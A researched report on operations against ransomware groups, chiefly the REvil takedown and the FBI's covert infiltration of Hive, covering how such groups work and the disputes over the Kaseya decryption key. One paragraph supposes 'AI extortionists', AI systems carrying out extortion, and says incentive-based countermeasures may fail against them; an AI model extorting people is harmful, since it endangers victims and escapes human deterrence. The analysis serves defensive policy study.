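# Takedowns, infiltration and cryptocurrency seizures against ransomware groups

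## How ransomware groups work and where they can be attacked

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Criminals have used it against hospitals, schools, local governments, a major US fuel pipeline and thousands of private companies. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury unit that collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, counted 4,194 incidents and more than $2.1 billion in ransoms between 2022 and 2024. Payments peaked at about $1.1 billion in 2023 and have fallen since. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, the cryptocurrency analysis company Chainalysis put the 2025 total at $820 million, 8 per cent less than in 2024, even though the number of victims rose by half.

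The modern ransomware business began in 2013. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency, describes how the makers of a program called CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency that year. Early attackers locked single computers. From about 2018 they targeted the networks of whole organisations, which could pay far more, and began to steal data as well as encrypt it. Since 2020 police, intelligence agencies and armed forces have responded by breaking into the groups' servers, copying their decryption keys, seizing their ransoms and naming their members.

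### Operators and affiliates

The most common business model is ransomware-as-a-service, in which operators supply the software and websites, and affiliates use them to attack victims in return for a share of the ransom. The fullest public description of this arrangement is in the US Department of Justice's (2024) indictment of Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian accused of running the LockBit group. The indictment alleges that Khoroshev gave each new affiliate a "panel", a private website where the affiliate could generate a copy of the ransomware for a particular victim (a "build"), negotiate with that victim and publish stolen files.

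The panel also let the operator monitor his affiliates. According to the indictment, Khoroshev read their negotiations and sometimes joined in, kept lists of each affiliate's victims, and in some cases demanded and stored affiliates' identity documents. A service that saves affiliates a lot of work therefore also collects evidence about all of them in one place.

Khoroshev typically took 20 per cent of each ransom and left the affiliate the rest. Operators used to keep more. According to the NCSC, their usual share was about 45 per cent until shortly before 2023, when competition was pushing it down. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the yearly cybercrime review by the EU police agency Europol, reports that Qilin, a leading group of 2025, leaves affiliates 80 to 85 per cent. Skilled affiliates can take their work elsewhere, so operators have to compete for them on price, tools and reputation.

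Europol distinguishes between public programmes that almost anyone can join, semi-closed programmes that recruit selectively, and closed groups whose members write their own software and carry out their own attacks. Closed groups buy less from other criminals and so leave fewer traces in seized or leaked records. Criminals can also buy ransomware code cheaply. The NCSC found the source code of one ransomware family, Dharma, on sale for $2,000, and leaks have made the code of LockBit 3.0 and of Conti, another large group, widely available. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, though many of the same people work under several of them.

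### From access to theft

An attack often begins with criminals who take no part in the extortion. Some spread malware that steals passwords saved in web browsers. Others scan the internet for devices with known flaws, or spread a loader, which infects a computer and then installs other malware. They can sell what they find to an access broker, who checks that the login works, estimates the size of the network, looks up the company's revenue and resells the access at a higher price. The broker needs little more than an account on a criminal forum, a good reputation there and a cryptocurrency wallet.

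Buying access to a hacked network is cheap. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ reported by The Record. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to the brokers who sell access, less than 2 per cent of the ransom payments it traced. It expects the $14 million figure to grow as it identifies more of the brokers' wallets.

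Affiliates also break in by themselves. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) covers the ransomware cases that Google's incident responders handled in 2025. In a third of them, the intruders had exploited, or probably exploited, a software flaw, most often in the firewalls and remote-access devices that guard a company's network. Where the responders could identify how the intruders got in, 21 per cent of cases involved stolen credentials.

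Once inside the victim's network, the affiliate works from rented servers, often supplied by bulletproof hosting firms, which ignore complaints and police requests. The affiliate tries to gain administrator rights and find the backups and any files that would harm the victim if published. In one case the intruders searched for "passport" and "cyber insurance". An insurance policy would have shown them how much the victim could pay.

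The affiliate then copies files out of the victim's network. Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected data theft in 77 per cent of the 2025 cases, up from 57 per cent in 2024. Some of the data went to commercial storage services such as MEGA, OneDrive and Google Drive. LockBit offered its affiliates StealBit, a tool for copying out files that ran on servers in several countries. The destination matters to investigators because commercial storage companies will usually obey a court order, while bulletproof hosts will not.

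### Encryption and the missing key

The affiliate now runs the build across the network. The build typically encrypts documents, images, databases and source code, and sometimes whole virtual machines, according to the *Data Encrypted for Impact* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Most ransomware also deletes any backups it can reach.

Ransomware groups keep control of a victim's files through public-key encryption, which uses a pair of keys generated together. The public key locks data and only the matching private key unlocks it. Knowing the public key gives no practical way to work out the private key. In a typical design, the service creates a new pair for each victim, puts the public key into the build and keeps the private key on the operator's server. On the victim's machines, the program uses a fast cipher to encrypt each file with a new key, locks that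 key with the public key and erases the unlocked copy. An analyst who later takes the program apart finds only the public key, so the victim still needs the private key from the operator's server to decrypt the files.

Unless the ransomware's programmer made a mistake, nobody can decrypt the files without the key. But an operator who wants to sell decryption keys has to store them, usually for many victims and on a machine that affiliates can reach over the internet. Anyone who gets into that machine can copy the keys, as the FBI did with the group Hive.

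### Negotiation and double extortion

The program leaves a ransom note with a deadline and directions to a chat page. The chat page, the panel and the leak site (the public website where a group names victims and publishes their data) usually have Tor addresses. Tor is a network of relays that hides where internet traffic comes from and where it goes. Public records link an ordinary web address to a server at a hosting company. A Tor address is a long string of letters and digits ending in ".onion", and the Tor Project explains that this string is itself a public key. The site signs its directory entry with the matching private key, and the visitor's browser checks the signature against the address. The connection then passes through six relays, three chosen by each side, so neither side learns where the other is.

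Police therefore cannot find the server by looking up the address, and there is no registry that a court could order to redirect it. But anyone who copies the site's private key can put up a different page at the same address, and visitors' browsers will accept it as genuine.

Double extortion means encrypting the victim's data and threatening to publish it. LockBit routinely demanded one payment for the decryption key and another for a promise to delete what it had stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2024). The threat to publish became more important as companies got better at restoring their systems. Sadayappan and colleagues cite figures from the security company Unit 42 showing that nearly half of victims recovered from backups in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2022. Groups also phone staff and flood the victim's website with traffic to add pressure. Some use the fear of fines under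 data-protection law, although the NCSC points out that a company can be liable for failing to protect data whether or not the criminals publish it.

Victims who pay for a decryption key can test whether it works, but those who pay for stolen data to be deleted cannot verify the deletion. The seized LockBit servers held data from victims who had paid to have it destroyed. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a newer case, in which a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue in June 2026 and reportedly received a ransom for deleting them. It then emerged that a second criminal group had kept samples. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 only 15 per cent of its clients who faced a threat of publication alone chose to pay, a historic low. The average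 ransom paid that quarter was $1.88 million and the median $150,000, a gap that Coveware attributes mainly to a few very large payments, notably by law firms.

### Payment, division and laundering

A victim who agrees to pay receives a cryptocurrency address, usually for Bitcoin. The address is like an account number that anyone can pay into. Spending the money requires a private key, and whoever holds that key controls the money without needing a bank. A wallet is the software or device that stores these keys. The operator and affiliate split the payment and then handle their shares separately.

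Ransomware groups need to turn their coins into money they can spend. Investigators can follow Bitcoin transactions because they are public, so the criminals pay others to hide where the coins go. Mixers pool many users' coins to obscure which payment came from whom. Other services swap coins from one cryptocurrency network to another, which Europol says grew markedly in 2025. The criminals then usually cash out at an exchange or a shop that trades cryptocurrency for cash. A custodial exchange holds its customers' coins itself, so a court can order it to freeze them. Some exchanges cooperate with the criminals instead, and the US Treasury sanctioned one of these, SUEX.

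### Where an outsider can intervene

Each of these steps depends on something that an outsider might take, expose or shut down. *The Ransomware Playbook and How to Disrupt It* (Smeets, 2025) divides the process into 11 stages and reviews what governments have done about them. *Counter Ransomware Interventions 2024* (INTERPOL, 2024) compares nine kinds of countermeasure, including some that work on the victim's side, such as insurance and safer software design. Governments act against the criminals themselves at six points.

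| Point | What an outsider can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Seize, copy or disable the panel, leak site and data stores | The group can rent new machines and restore its own backups |
| Decryption keys | Copy them and give them to victims | Keys do nothing about data already stolen |
| Money | Seize coins with the wallet's private key, or have an exchange freeze them | Coins stay out of reach if police have neither the key nor a cooperative exchange |
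| Identities | Name, charge or sanction members | A named suspect in a safe haven can carry on |
| Persons | Arrest and extradite them | The country where they live has to help |
| Suppliers | Close access brokers, loaders, hosting firms and mixers | Competitors take over their customers |

One operation can hit several of these at once. SecurityWeek reported that the action against LockBit in February 2024 took down 34 servers, closed more than 14,000 accounts, froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts and led to two arrests. Timing is a weakness of most of them. INTERPOL judges that police operations are unlikely to help during an attack and are more useful afterwards, when they can supply decryption keys.

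These methods either remove a capability or change incentives. After police wipe a server or take the coins from a wallet, the group can no longer use them. Methods that change incentives leave the group able to attack, but it expects less money, more danger or fewer partners. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a measure would work on somebody with no fear of prison, no greed and no reputation to protect. Copying decryption keys would work on such a person, but publishing an operator's name would not. Most sanctions would not either, though they also affect victims by making it illegal to pay.

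Seizing a ransomware group's money can also damage trust in the group. According to the NCSC, the DarkSide brand collapsed after US authorities seized cryptocurrency from the affiliate who had attacked the Colonial Pipeline. The seizure took only that affiliate's coins, so most of the damage must have come from others becoming less willing to work with DarkSide. Conti shows the effect of losing money more directly, without police involvement. Its leader left in early 2022, apparently with most of the funds, and the remaining managers had to disband the staff temporarily because they could not pay wages.

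Phipps and Nurse (2026) focus largely on incentives in *Inside ransomware groups*. They draw on more than 500 sources on Conti, LockBit and BlackCat and conclude that such groups run like businesses and care about their brands. They recommend damaging those brands, going after affiliate networks and exposing key members. This makes some sense because trust is harder to replace than code and servers. But changing incentives can also backfire. INTERPOL warns that sanctions may lead some groups to avoid a country and others to attack it in defiance.

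The record of operations against ransomware groups is relevant to AI extortionists, meaning AI systems that carry out extortion themselves, whether or not a person directs them. Like a ransomware group, such a system would need servers, keys and money that outsiders could take away. But it might not fear prison or value a reputation, so methods that work by changing a criminal's incentives may be much less effective against it.

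No single authority has all the powers these operations need. Police can search premises, seize servers and make arrests, but mostly only in their own country, and elsewhere they depend on foreign colleagues. Prosecutors bring charges and ask courts for warrants, forfeiture and extradition. In Britain they can charge operators and affiliates with different crimes, because the Computer Misuse Act treats supplying ransomware and using it as separate offences. Finance ministries, often together with foreign ministries, impose sanctions that freeze assets and forbid payments. Intelligence agencies can spy on groups abroad and pass on what they learn, though they may be unwilling to reveal in court how they learned it. Where their law allows, armed forces with cyber units can disable servers in another country even when no arrest or trial is planned. The United States has used its military in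 this way against the group REvil.

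## Breaking into a group's servers: REvil and the US military

REvil was a Russian-speaking ransomware service that began in April 2019. In June 2021 it attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor, and collected $11 million. Over the next few months a foreign intelligence service, the FBI and US Cyber Command (the American military's main hacking unit) all worked against the group, and it closed in October. Officials have confirmed only parts of what the agencies did. The rest comes from press reports citing unnamed sources and from the criminals, who discussed the operation on a forum as it happened.

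### From the first intrusion to the shutdown

The fullest account is Alperovitch and Ward's *REvil Is Down—For Now* (2021). An intelligence service from an undisclosed allied country secretly broke into REvil's servers, probably to gather intelligence, and copied a decryption key and the private keys of the group's Tor sites. The date is uncertain. Alperovitch and Ward place the break-in in July, but Packet Storm's summary of the Washington Post's reporting, *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks*, suggests that the FBI gained access to the servers between the JBS attack and REvil's next big attack.

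That attack came over the 4 July weekend. Kaseya, a Florida company, sells software that IT contractors use to run other firms' computers, so the attackers could reach the contractors' customers as well. Kaseya counted 54 clients infected directly and estimated that the attack reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses. *Countering Ransomware* (Radu, 2025) lists victims in 17 countries, including nurseries, schools, pharmacies and supermarkets. REvil demanded $70 million.

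On 9 July the White House announced that President Biden had told President Putin that the United States would take "any necessary action" to defend itself, according to the law journal article *The Biden Administration Cracks Down on Ransomware* (2022). On 13 July REvil's websites went offline and its leader, who called himself Unknown or UNKN, disappeared. The Post later reported that the US government had not intervened, though the timing had suggested a government operation. According to The Record's *REvil gang shuts down for the second time* (2021), Unknown took down the servers and left with the group's money, so the group could not pay many of its affiliates. The remaining members wrote instead that they had gone offline by choice while they tried to find out whether police had caught him, and that they eventually presumed he was dead.

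The group came back in early September under the same name and restored its old Tor sites from backups to prove its identity. The backups contained internal systems that law enforcement already controlled, according to a Reuters story carried as Arab News' *Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline* (2021). By keeping the old addresses, the group also kept their private keys, which the foreign service had copied.

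According to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *A US/Foreign Government Operation Hijacked the Servers of a Major Ransomware Gang*, the FBI passed what it had obtained to Cyber Command, which used it to hijack the sites. On 17 October REvil's new administrator, 0_neday, announced on a Russian-language forum that someone had taken the group's domains using Unknown's keys. The group searched its servers, found nothing and went on sending decryption keys to victims who had paid. A second search found traces of the summer's intrusion. "The server was compromised, and they were looking for me," 0_neday wrote, before wishing everyone good luck and leaving.

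### Taking over a Tor address

Browsers identify a Tor site by the signature on its directory entry, whichever machine the site runs on. The entry lists a few relays, called "introduction points", through which visitors can ask to connect. Anyone with a copy of the site's private key can sign a new entry listing different relays that lead to a different server. The Tor Project explains that anyone using the address connects to whichever computer controls the key.

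In October 2021 REvil's server and Cyber Command's copy were using the same address. Alperovitch and Ward describe a collision between the two that kept visitors from reaching the Happy Blog, REvil's leak site. REvil could not fix this by changing the key, because a new key means a new address. It would have had to set up new sites and convince victims and affiliates that they were genuine.

Somebody apparently also had access to the server. 0_neday wrote that the intruder had deleted the path to his site from Tor's settings file and put another in its place "so that I would go there". Flashpoint's *REvil Disappears Again* (2021) adds that the hijacker removed his access to a hidden administration server. A copied Tor key alone would not allow either change, but both fit press reports that the FBI and its partner could get into the machines.

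### Why REvil gave up

REvil could have kept operating after it lost the addresses, because it still had its software and could have rented new servers and made new keys. Alperovitch and Ward argue that fear of arrest ended the group. Its members kept working after the hijacking and stopped only when they found the older intrusion, which might have revealed who they were.

The Record puts more weight on REvil's reputation. Affiliates were still trying to recover the money Unknown had taken. They also accused REvil's programmers of hiding a backdoor that let the operators deal with victims directly and keep the affiliates' share. Flashpoint found the group offering recruits 90 per cent of each ransom, an unusually high share. After 0_neday's announcement, LockBit's spokesman claimed that the September comeback had been an FBI trap for affiliates, and several other criminals agreed. The next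 day the forum's moderators advised users to block REvil's accounts.

The timing supports Alperovitch and Ward, because REvil's members returned in September even though they knew about their debts and bad reputation. But they would have had more reason to rebuild if affiliates had still trusted them. A group that didn't fear prison or need partners could have published new addresses and carried on.

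In October, the hijacking also ended the foreign service's secret access to a working ransomware group. Cyber Command's duplicate site prompted the search that exposed this access, as Uren (2021) pointed out at the time in *Srsly Risky Biz*. Closing the group may have been worth it, but the governments lost a chance to keep collecting evidence about its members. It is unclear whether Cyber Command expected this.

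### The dispute over the Kaseya key

One of the keys copied from REvil's servers could unlock the files of everyone hit through Kaseya. The FBI held it for almost three weeks before giving it to Kaseya on 21 July. When the Washington Post revealed this in September, members of Congress from both parties wanted to know why the FBI had waited.

According to the Post's report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*, the FBI was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to warn the group. Other agencies agreed to the delay. A government assessment had also found that the harm was less severe than officials first feared. REvil vanished on 13 July, before the FBI could act.

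FBI director Christopher Wray emphasised a different reason when Senator Gary Peters questioned him that month. He told the Senate's homeland security committee that decryption keys need a lot of testing and that several agencies had made the decision together, aiming for "maximum impact" (SecureWorld, 2021). He declined to give details because the investigation was still running. Carolyn Maloney and James Comer, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Oversight Committee (2021), then wrote to Wray asking for a briefing. At a hearing on 16 November, Comer complained that they had never received one.

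The officials who testified that day defended the delay. Bryan Vorndran, head of the FBI's cyber division, compared it to choosing a slower treatment that cures a disease over a quick one that works less well. He also told the House Oversight Committee that criminals had written the decryption software, and that the FBI had tested it repeatedly to check whether it opened new holes in victims' networks. Chris Inglis, the National Cyber Director, argued that acting at once may reveal what the government knows and let the criminals escape with access to companies they have not yet attacked. He also said that waiting too long leaves too many victims.

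Nobody gave Congress a figure for what the delay cost. Vorndran said he was not prepared to answer when asked whether the FBI had estimated it. Analysts cited by the Post put the avoidable recovery costs in the millions of dollars. Comer spoke of hundreds of millions but gave no source. Many businesses had already rebuilt their systems by the time the key arrived, and Kaseya did not know how many of its 54 clients managed to use it.

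Neither reason fully explains the timing. After 13 July there was no active group left to surprise, yet the FBI kept the key for another eight days. It may have expected REvil to return, as the group later did. Testing the key was sensible but may not have needed so long. When Kaseya received the key, it asked the security company Emsisoft to build a new decryption tool. Kaseya released that tool the following day, according to MSSP Alert's *FBI Withheld REvil Ransomware Decryptor Key as Some MSPs Suffered Encryption*. Emsisoft already knew REvil's software well, and the FBI's earlier tests may have helped.

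Releasing the key did less damage to the operation than officials had feared. REvil's members could have guessed in July that someone had been inside their servers, but they restored the same systems in September. The Post described the FBI's access while they were back at work, and they seem to have missed the article. The FBI could not have counted on such carelessness, but the case is a reason to doubt that helping victims early always ruins an operation.

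### What officials have confirmed

Vorndran confirmed in his testimony that the FBI had the key and worked on a safe way to deliver it. Inglis confirmed that the agencies consulted had agreed on the delay, although his own office did not exist then. Neither said how the government got the key.

General Paul Nakasone, who led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, spoke about military action in general terms. At a conference in October 2021, he said that two years earlier he would have called ransomware a crime for the FBI to handle, but that he now considered it a matter of national security (Breaking Defense, 2021). Lillis and Lyngaas report in *Cyber Command head says US has carried out a ‘surge’* that in early November he described a three-month "surge" against ransomware that included going after the groups' money. On 4 December he told the New York Times that "we have taken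 actions and we have imposed costs". CyberScoop's *Cyber Command boss acknowledges US military actions against ransomware groups* notes that a military spokesperson also confirmed offensive operations to CNN.

"Imposing costs" is the military's phrase for punitive hacking. Nakasone would not name the groups or describe what his units had done to them, so the claim that Cyber Command hijacked REvil's sites rests on officials who spoke anonymously to the Post and the Times. Reuters relied on three private experts working with the US government and one former official. Of the four, only Tom Kellermann, an adviser to the US Secret Service, gave his name. The White House and the FBI declined to comment to Reuters.

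The newspapers also disagree about the date of Cyber Command's action. The Times, as quoted in *U.S. Military Has Acted Against Ransomware Groups, General Acknowledges* (2021), put it in September, while the Post put it in October. 0_neday's messages support October, at least for the part that REvil noticed. The messages don't show who was responsible, but they are the best evidence that a hijacking took place, since he had no obvious reason to invent one that would ruin his business.

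Public information about Cyber Command's reported operation against Trickbot is similarly limited. Trickbot was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely and used to deliver other malware. The Post reported in October 2020 that Cyber Command had tried to disrupt it, hoping to limit any effect on that year's presidential election. CyberScoop also describes only an attempt to disable it.

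### Police or armed forces

The REvil operation passed from an intelligence service to the police and then to the military. People disagree about whether soldiers should do this kind of work. For *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, Wilde and Landi (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, lawyers and security specialists and concluded that police should usually lead, with military help in the most serious cases.

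| | Police | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A judge's warrant | Military and national security powers |
| Speed | Slower, especially when they need foreign help | Usually faster |
| Evidence for trial | The defence can examine how police obtained it | Commanders usually want to keep their methods secret |
| Consent of the host country | Expected, but hard to seek if the server's location is hidden | Rarely available from a hostile country |
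| Risk of escalation | Lower | Higher |

A change to court rules in 2016 gave American police much of their power to hack criminals. Before then, a judge could usually approve searches only within his or her own district, which was little use when nobody knew where a computer was. In 2015 the FBI secretly ran a seized child abuse website for two weeks and used malware to identify its visitors. Some successfully contested the charges because the warrant did not cover computers in other districts. Under the revised Rule 41, one warrant can cover any number of devices if the suspects have hidden their location, for instance with Tor, or if the victims are in at least five districts. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands also widened police hacking powers between 2016 and 2019.

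Police can now use a warrant to disable a criminal network or delete malware from victims' computers without planning to prosecute anyone. Some lawyers think this stretches the idea of a warrant too far. It is also unclear who would pay if police software damaged an innocent company's network.

Kellermann told Reuters that the Justice Department gained a legal basis for seeking help from the Defense Department and intelligence agencies when it decided to treat ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure as a national security threat, similar to terrorism. Wilde and Landi point out that ransomware criminals are civilians, which raises the question of whether international law allows armed forces to target them.

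Military units can often move faster than courts, because a formal request for another country's legal help may take months or years. But coordination also causes delay. In the Kaseya case the FBI already had the key, and Wray attributed part of the delay in releasing it to consultation with other agencies and allies. Involving the military adds another organisation to consult.

Police and the military also differ in how much they have to disclose. In November 2026 an international police coalition disrupted 235 servers and 257 domains connected to the malware programs StealC, Gootloader and CastleRAT. Greig (2026) reported in *DOJ* that US prosecutors unsealed court documents about Gootloader the same week. Outsiders can use such documents to check what the police did and on what authority. Five years earlier, Nakasone would not name his command's targets. Secrecy protects methods that a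 unit may want to use again, but it makes abuses and failures harder to detect.

Getting the host country's consent is a problem for police as well as the military. Investigators may not learn which country a Tor server is in until they have broken into it. Rule 41 in effect lets American police treat a computer in an unknown place as if it were in the United States, even though governments broadly agree that hacking into another country's computers can violate its sovereignty. Wilde and Landi suggest that friendly countries agree in advance on when they will accept each other's operations, though this would not help with servers in Russia.

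Military hacking is more likely than police hacking to look like an attack by one state on another. Wilde and Landi fear that using it against criminals sets a precedent and could provoke more cyberattacks between states than it prevents. The public record of the REvil case does not support this fear. In January 2022, about ten weeks after the Post reported Cyber Command's role, Russia arrested 14 alleged members of the group and said it was responding to an American request. But Russia was then close to invading Ukraine, and experts read the arrests as a warning that such cooperation would end if the West imposed sanctions.

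## Staying hidden to collect decryption keys: Hive

The police hacked Hive themselves and kept it secret for half a year. Hive was a ransomware service that began in June 2021 and attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries. In August 2021, during a surge of COVID-19, its affiliates encrypted a Midwestern US hospital's computers. The hospital could not accept new patients and had to pay to recover its data, according to *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive*, a speech given the day after the police shut the service down.

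FBI agents got into Hive's control panel in late July 2022 and gave victims decryption keys until 25 January 2023, when the FBI and German, Dutch and other partners shut Hive down. Officials usually say the infiltration lasted seven months, though it was closer to six.

### Inside the panel

BornCity's *Hive ransomware infrastructure seized by law enforcement (Jan. 2023)* (2023) reports that Hive had about 70 German victims, three of them in the southern state of Baden-Württemberg, and that detectives from the town of Esslingen came across the network while investigating an attack on one of these three companies. Stuttgart prosecutors said that the detectives gave their foreign partners "the crucial clue", according to Bloomberg's *Hive Ransomware Site Targeted in Joint US-German Operation* (2023). The public record does not explain how the FBI got from that clue into the panel.

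In The Record's *Knocking down Hive* (2023), Bryan Smith, a section chief in the FBI's cybercrime division, said the agents, from the Tampa office, did not know whether their access would last an hour or a week. They therefore immediately began generating decryptors, the programs that use a victim's key to unlock its files. Smith said that they "operated like an affiliate" and created the decryptors themselves, while other officials spoke of stealing keys. Both descriptions probably refer to the same thing, since Hive must already have held each victim's key, and the panel could turn it into a working decryptor on request.

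The panel also showed the agents every victim, and only 20 to 25 per cent of them had reported the attack to the FBI. In other cases, Smith said, the FBI has a decryptor but doesn't know who needs it. A few times the agents saw an intrusion before the encryption started and told the victim what traces to look for, so that it could remove the intruders in time.

### Delivering keys in secret

The agents first sent keys to everyone Hive had already attacked and then helped new victims. FBI field offices contacted victims in 48 US states, and agents posted abroad reached those in other countries. Some new victims received a key within hours of the encryption, according to the search warrant quoted in SC Media's *Hive takedown illustrates FBI’s evolution towards victim-recovery efforts*. In the Kaseya case, the FBI had taken almost three weeks to provide a key.

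If the FBI had published a decryption tool, Hive would have known something was wrong. When the FBI delivered keys one by one, the group saw only that a victim had stopped negotiating, which victims often do anyway. Hive could also have attributed its poor results to other events. Intel 471's *How Offensive Action is Countering Ransomware* (2023) notes that ransom payments were falling sharply across the industry. An independent researcher also released a Hive decryption tool at about the time of the infiltration, according to Computer Weekly, which could not establish whether the two were connected.

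Hive still had a fair chance of noticing the FBI. By November 2022 it had attacked about 1,300 known victims in 17 months, or 76 a month. The FBI helped 336 victims while it was inside, or about 56 a month. If Hive kept up its earlier pace, most of its new victims no longer needed to buy a key. Affiliates lost the most because they received 80 per cent of each ransom. An operator who checked the panel's records might also have found decryptors for victims who had never paid. Hundreds of organisations now knew that the FBI could unlock Hive's encryption, and any of them could have revealed it.

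Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, saw Hive rewriting its ransomware in mid-2022, according to CyberScoop's *FBI seizes Hive ransomware group infrastructure after lurking in servers for months*. A rewrite can defeat a decryption tool that relies on a flaw in the old code, but it would not have stopped agents who could get new decryptors from the panel.

### Deciding when to stop

The FBI had to weigh every key it released against the risk of discovery. Smith said the FBI asks whether a release would reveal the investigation, prevent it from acting against the criminals, or help one victim while denying justice to the rest. With Hive, it decided that the number of people it could help outweighed these concerns. It also wanted to cut the group's income until the business could no longer survive.

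Staying hidden also meant letting Hive keep operating. Its affiliates attacked a victim in California around 30 December and another in Florida in mid-January, about two weeks before the seizure. The FBI could give such victims decryption keys but could not get their stolen data back. Good Morning America reported that Hive had allegedly taken information on 270,000 people from a medical complex in Lake Charles, Louisiana, including medical records and some social security numbers. Closing the service in August might have prevented some of these thefts.

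But many of the attacks would probably have happened anyway, using another group's software. Mandiant had seen Hive affiliates use other ransomware, including Conti. If they had moved to a service the FBI had not infiltrated, the FBI would have had no keys for their victims. As long as Hive suspected nothing, an affiliate who stayed with it did less damage than one who left. The FBI helped 336 victims in about 26 weeks, so each extra week let it help about 13 more. But each week also gave the group another chance to find the agents, move its servers and destroy evidence.

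It is not clear why the FBI stopped in January. The Record's *We hacked the hackers* reports that officials decided to act after finding two of Hive's servers in Los Angeles. This is plausible, because an American judge could order the servers seized without help from another country. SC Media, however, listed the reason for the timing as still unknown.

### The seizure

Intel 471 notes that Hive hid its sites behind Tor and that nobody has explained how investigators found the servers' real addresses. Someone had leased the servers using three email addresses that the FBI linked to Hive's operators. One server was a backup for the leak site and the negotiation page. The other connected to the rest of Hive's systems and held members' messages and information on at least 250 affiliates, according to the FBI affidavit described in SC Media's *US, Europol seize Hive ransomware servers and leak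 sites*.

A warrant from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), filed on 23 January, allowed agents to take records of affiliates' identities and locations, as well as the private keys needed to take over Hive's Tor addresses. The FBI seized the Los Angeles servers on the night of 25 January and worked with German and Dutch police to take control of the servers and websites Hive used to communicate with its members. By morning the leak site showed a seizure notice in English and Russian.

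Authorities from 13 countries took part. Europol paid for planning meetings in Portugal and the Netherlands and helped analyse the malware and cryptocurrency payments, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities shut down HIVE ransomware infrastructure, provide decryption tools*.

### What the $130 million measures

Officials announced several large numbers at once, and press reports sometimes mixed them up. *Justice Department Thwarts ‘Hive’ Ransomware Scheme* (Schmitz, 2023) reproduces the Justice Department's press release, which separates the keys for current victims from those for earlier ones. Garland's speech links the $130 million to the current victims.

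| Number | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Over 300 (336 in the affidavit) | Victims under attack who received keys from July 2022 |
| Over 1,000 | Keys for victims whom Hive had attacked earlier |
| About 1,300 | The two groups together |
| Over 1,500 | All of Hive's known victims since June 2021 |
| $130 million | Ransoms demanded from the 300 or so victims under attack |

The $130 million comes to about $387,000 per victim. Three cases account for $18 million of it: demands for $5 million from a Texas school district, $3 million from a Louisiana hospital and $10 million from a food services company.

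The press release describes the total as "ransom demanded". Garland and his deputy, Lisa Monaco, called it payments, as in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*. Demands are higher than payments because some victims refuse to pay and others bargain. To estimate what Hive really lost, one can multiply the demands by the share of victims who would have paid and by the share of the demand they would have paid after bargaining. Suppose that 40 per cent would have paid and that they would have got a 50 per cent discount:

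$130 million × 0.40 × 0.50 = $26 million

These percentages are only assumptions, but Hive's past payments lead to a similar estimate. *We hacked the hackers* (Tucker and Bajak, 2023) reports that a US government advisory estimated the group had received about $100 million from 1,300 victims, or an average of $77,000 per victim, including those who paid nothing. For 336 victims, that again comes to about $26 million. This supports a figure of roughly a fifth of the official one, but it doesn't show whether 40 and 50 per cent are right, since other pairs of percentages give the same result.

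Smith called the $130 million very conservative because it leaves out what victims spend on lawyers and on specialists to repair their networks. He is partly right, but a victim with a key still has to remove the intruders and deal with the data theft. The total also leaves out any benefit from the 1,000 keys sent to earlier victims, some of whom recovered lost data. So the operation may well have saved victims more than $26 million, but $130 million is too high an estimate of the ransoms they would have paid.

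### Why there were no arrests

The FBI announced no arrests and no charges against Hive's developers. Garland would not say whether he expected any. Investigators with access to a panel can see what its users do, but the users go by nicknames, and the FBI was still working out who they were. Austin Berglas, a former FBI cyber official, told SC Media that such criminals are good at hiding their identities and often live in places without international police cooperation. ITPro's *US government offers $10 million reward in bid to track down Hive* reports that the US government later offered $10 million for information on Hive's leaders.

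On 21 November 2023 Ukrainian police arrested five people, including an alleged ringleader, and accused them of using Hive and three other kinds of ransomware. According to Computer Weekly, the arrests resulted from an investigation that had started nearly five years earlier. Hive did not yet exist then, so the case did not begin with the infiltration, though evidence from Hive's servers may have helped.

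### How analysts judged the operation

Berglas thought takedowns without arrests disrupt ransomware only briefly. John Hultquist, Mandiant's head of threat intelligence, expected no serious fall in attacks because a competitor would take Hive's place. But he thought rivals might hesitate to let affiliates target hospitals. Intel 471 judged the disruption a success and expected a short dip in attacks. Within a day of the announcement, several people associated with Hive had closed their accounts on three criminal forums, and other groups were already recruiting Hive's affiliates.

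The FBI's help for Hive's victims won praise from some of its critics, including Jim Langevin, a former congressman who had criticised its handling of the Kaseya key. The praise seems fair, because a school district that got its files back without paying still benefits even if a competitor replaces Hive's service. FBI director Christopher Wray said the public should expect more operations that help victims and seize servers or money, whether or not they lead to arrests.

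Later in 2023 the FBI used the same method against BlackCat, another ransomware service. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Affidavit in Support of Application for Search Warrant* (2023), dated 11 December, appears to belong to that case. In it, an agent from the Miami office asks to search a flash drive that the FBI already held.

### Hunters International

In October 2023, nine months after the seizure, a new ransomware service called Hunters International appeared. Researchers found that at least 60 per cent of its code matched Hive's, according to Blackpoint Cyber's *Hunters International* (2025). The new group said it had simply bought Hive's code and website software.

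The security company Group-IB concluded with moderate confidence that Hunters International was a rebranding of Hive. Other criminals called the group "Hive" in Russian, and some said its administrator had contacted them from a messaging account associated with Hive. The account is better evidence than the matching code, because a sale would explain the code more easily than the administrator's use of an old Hive account.

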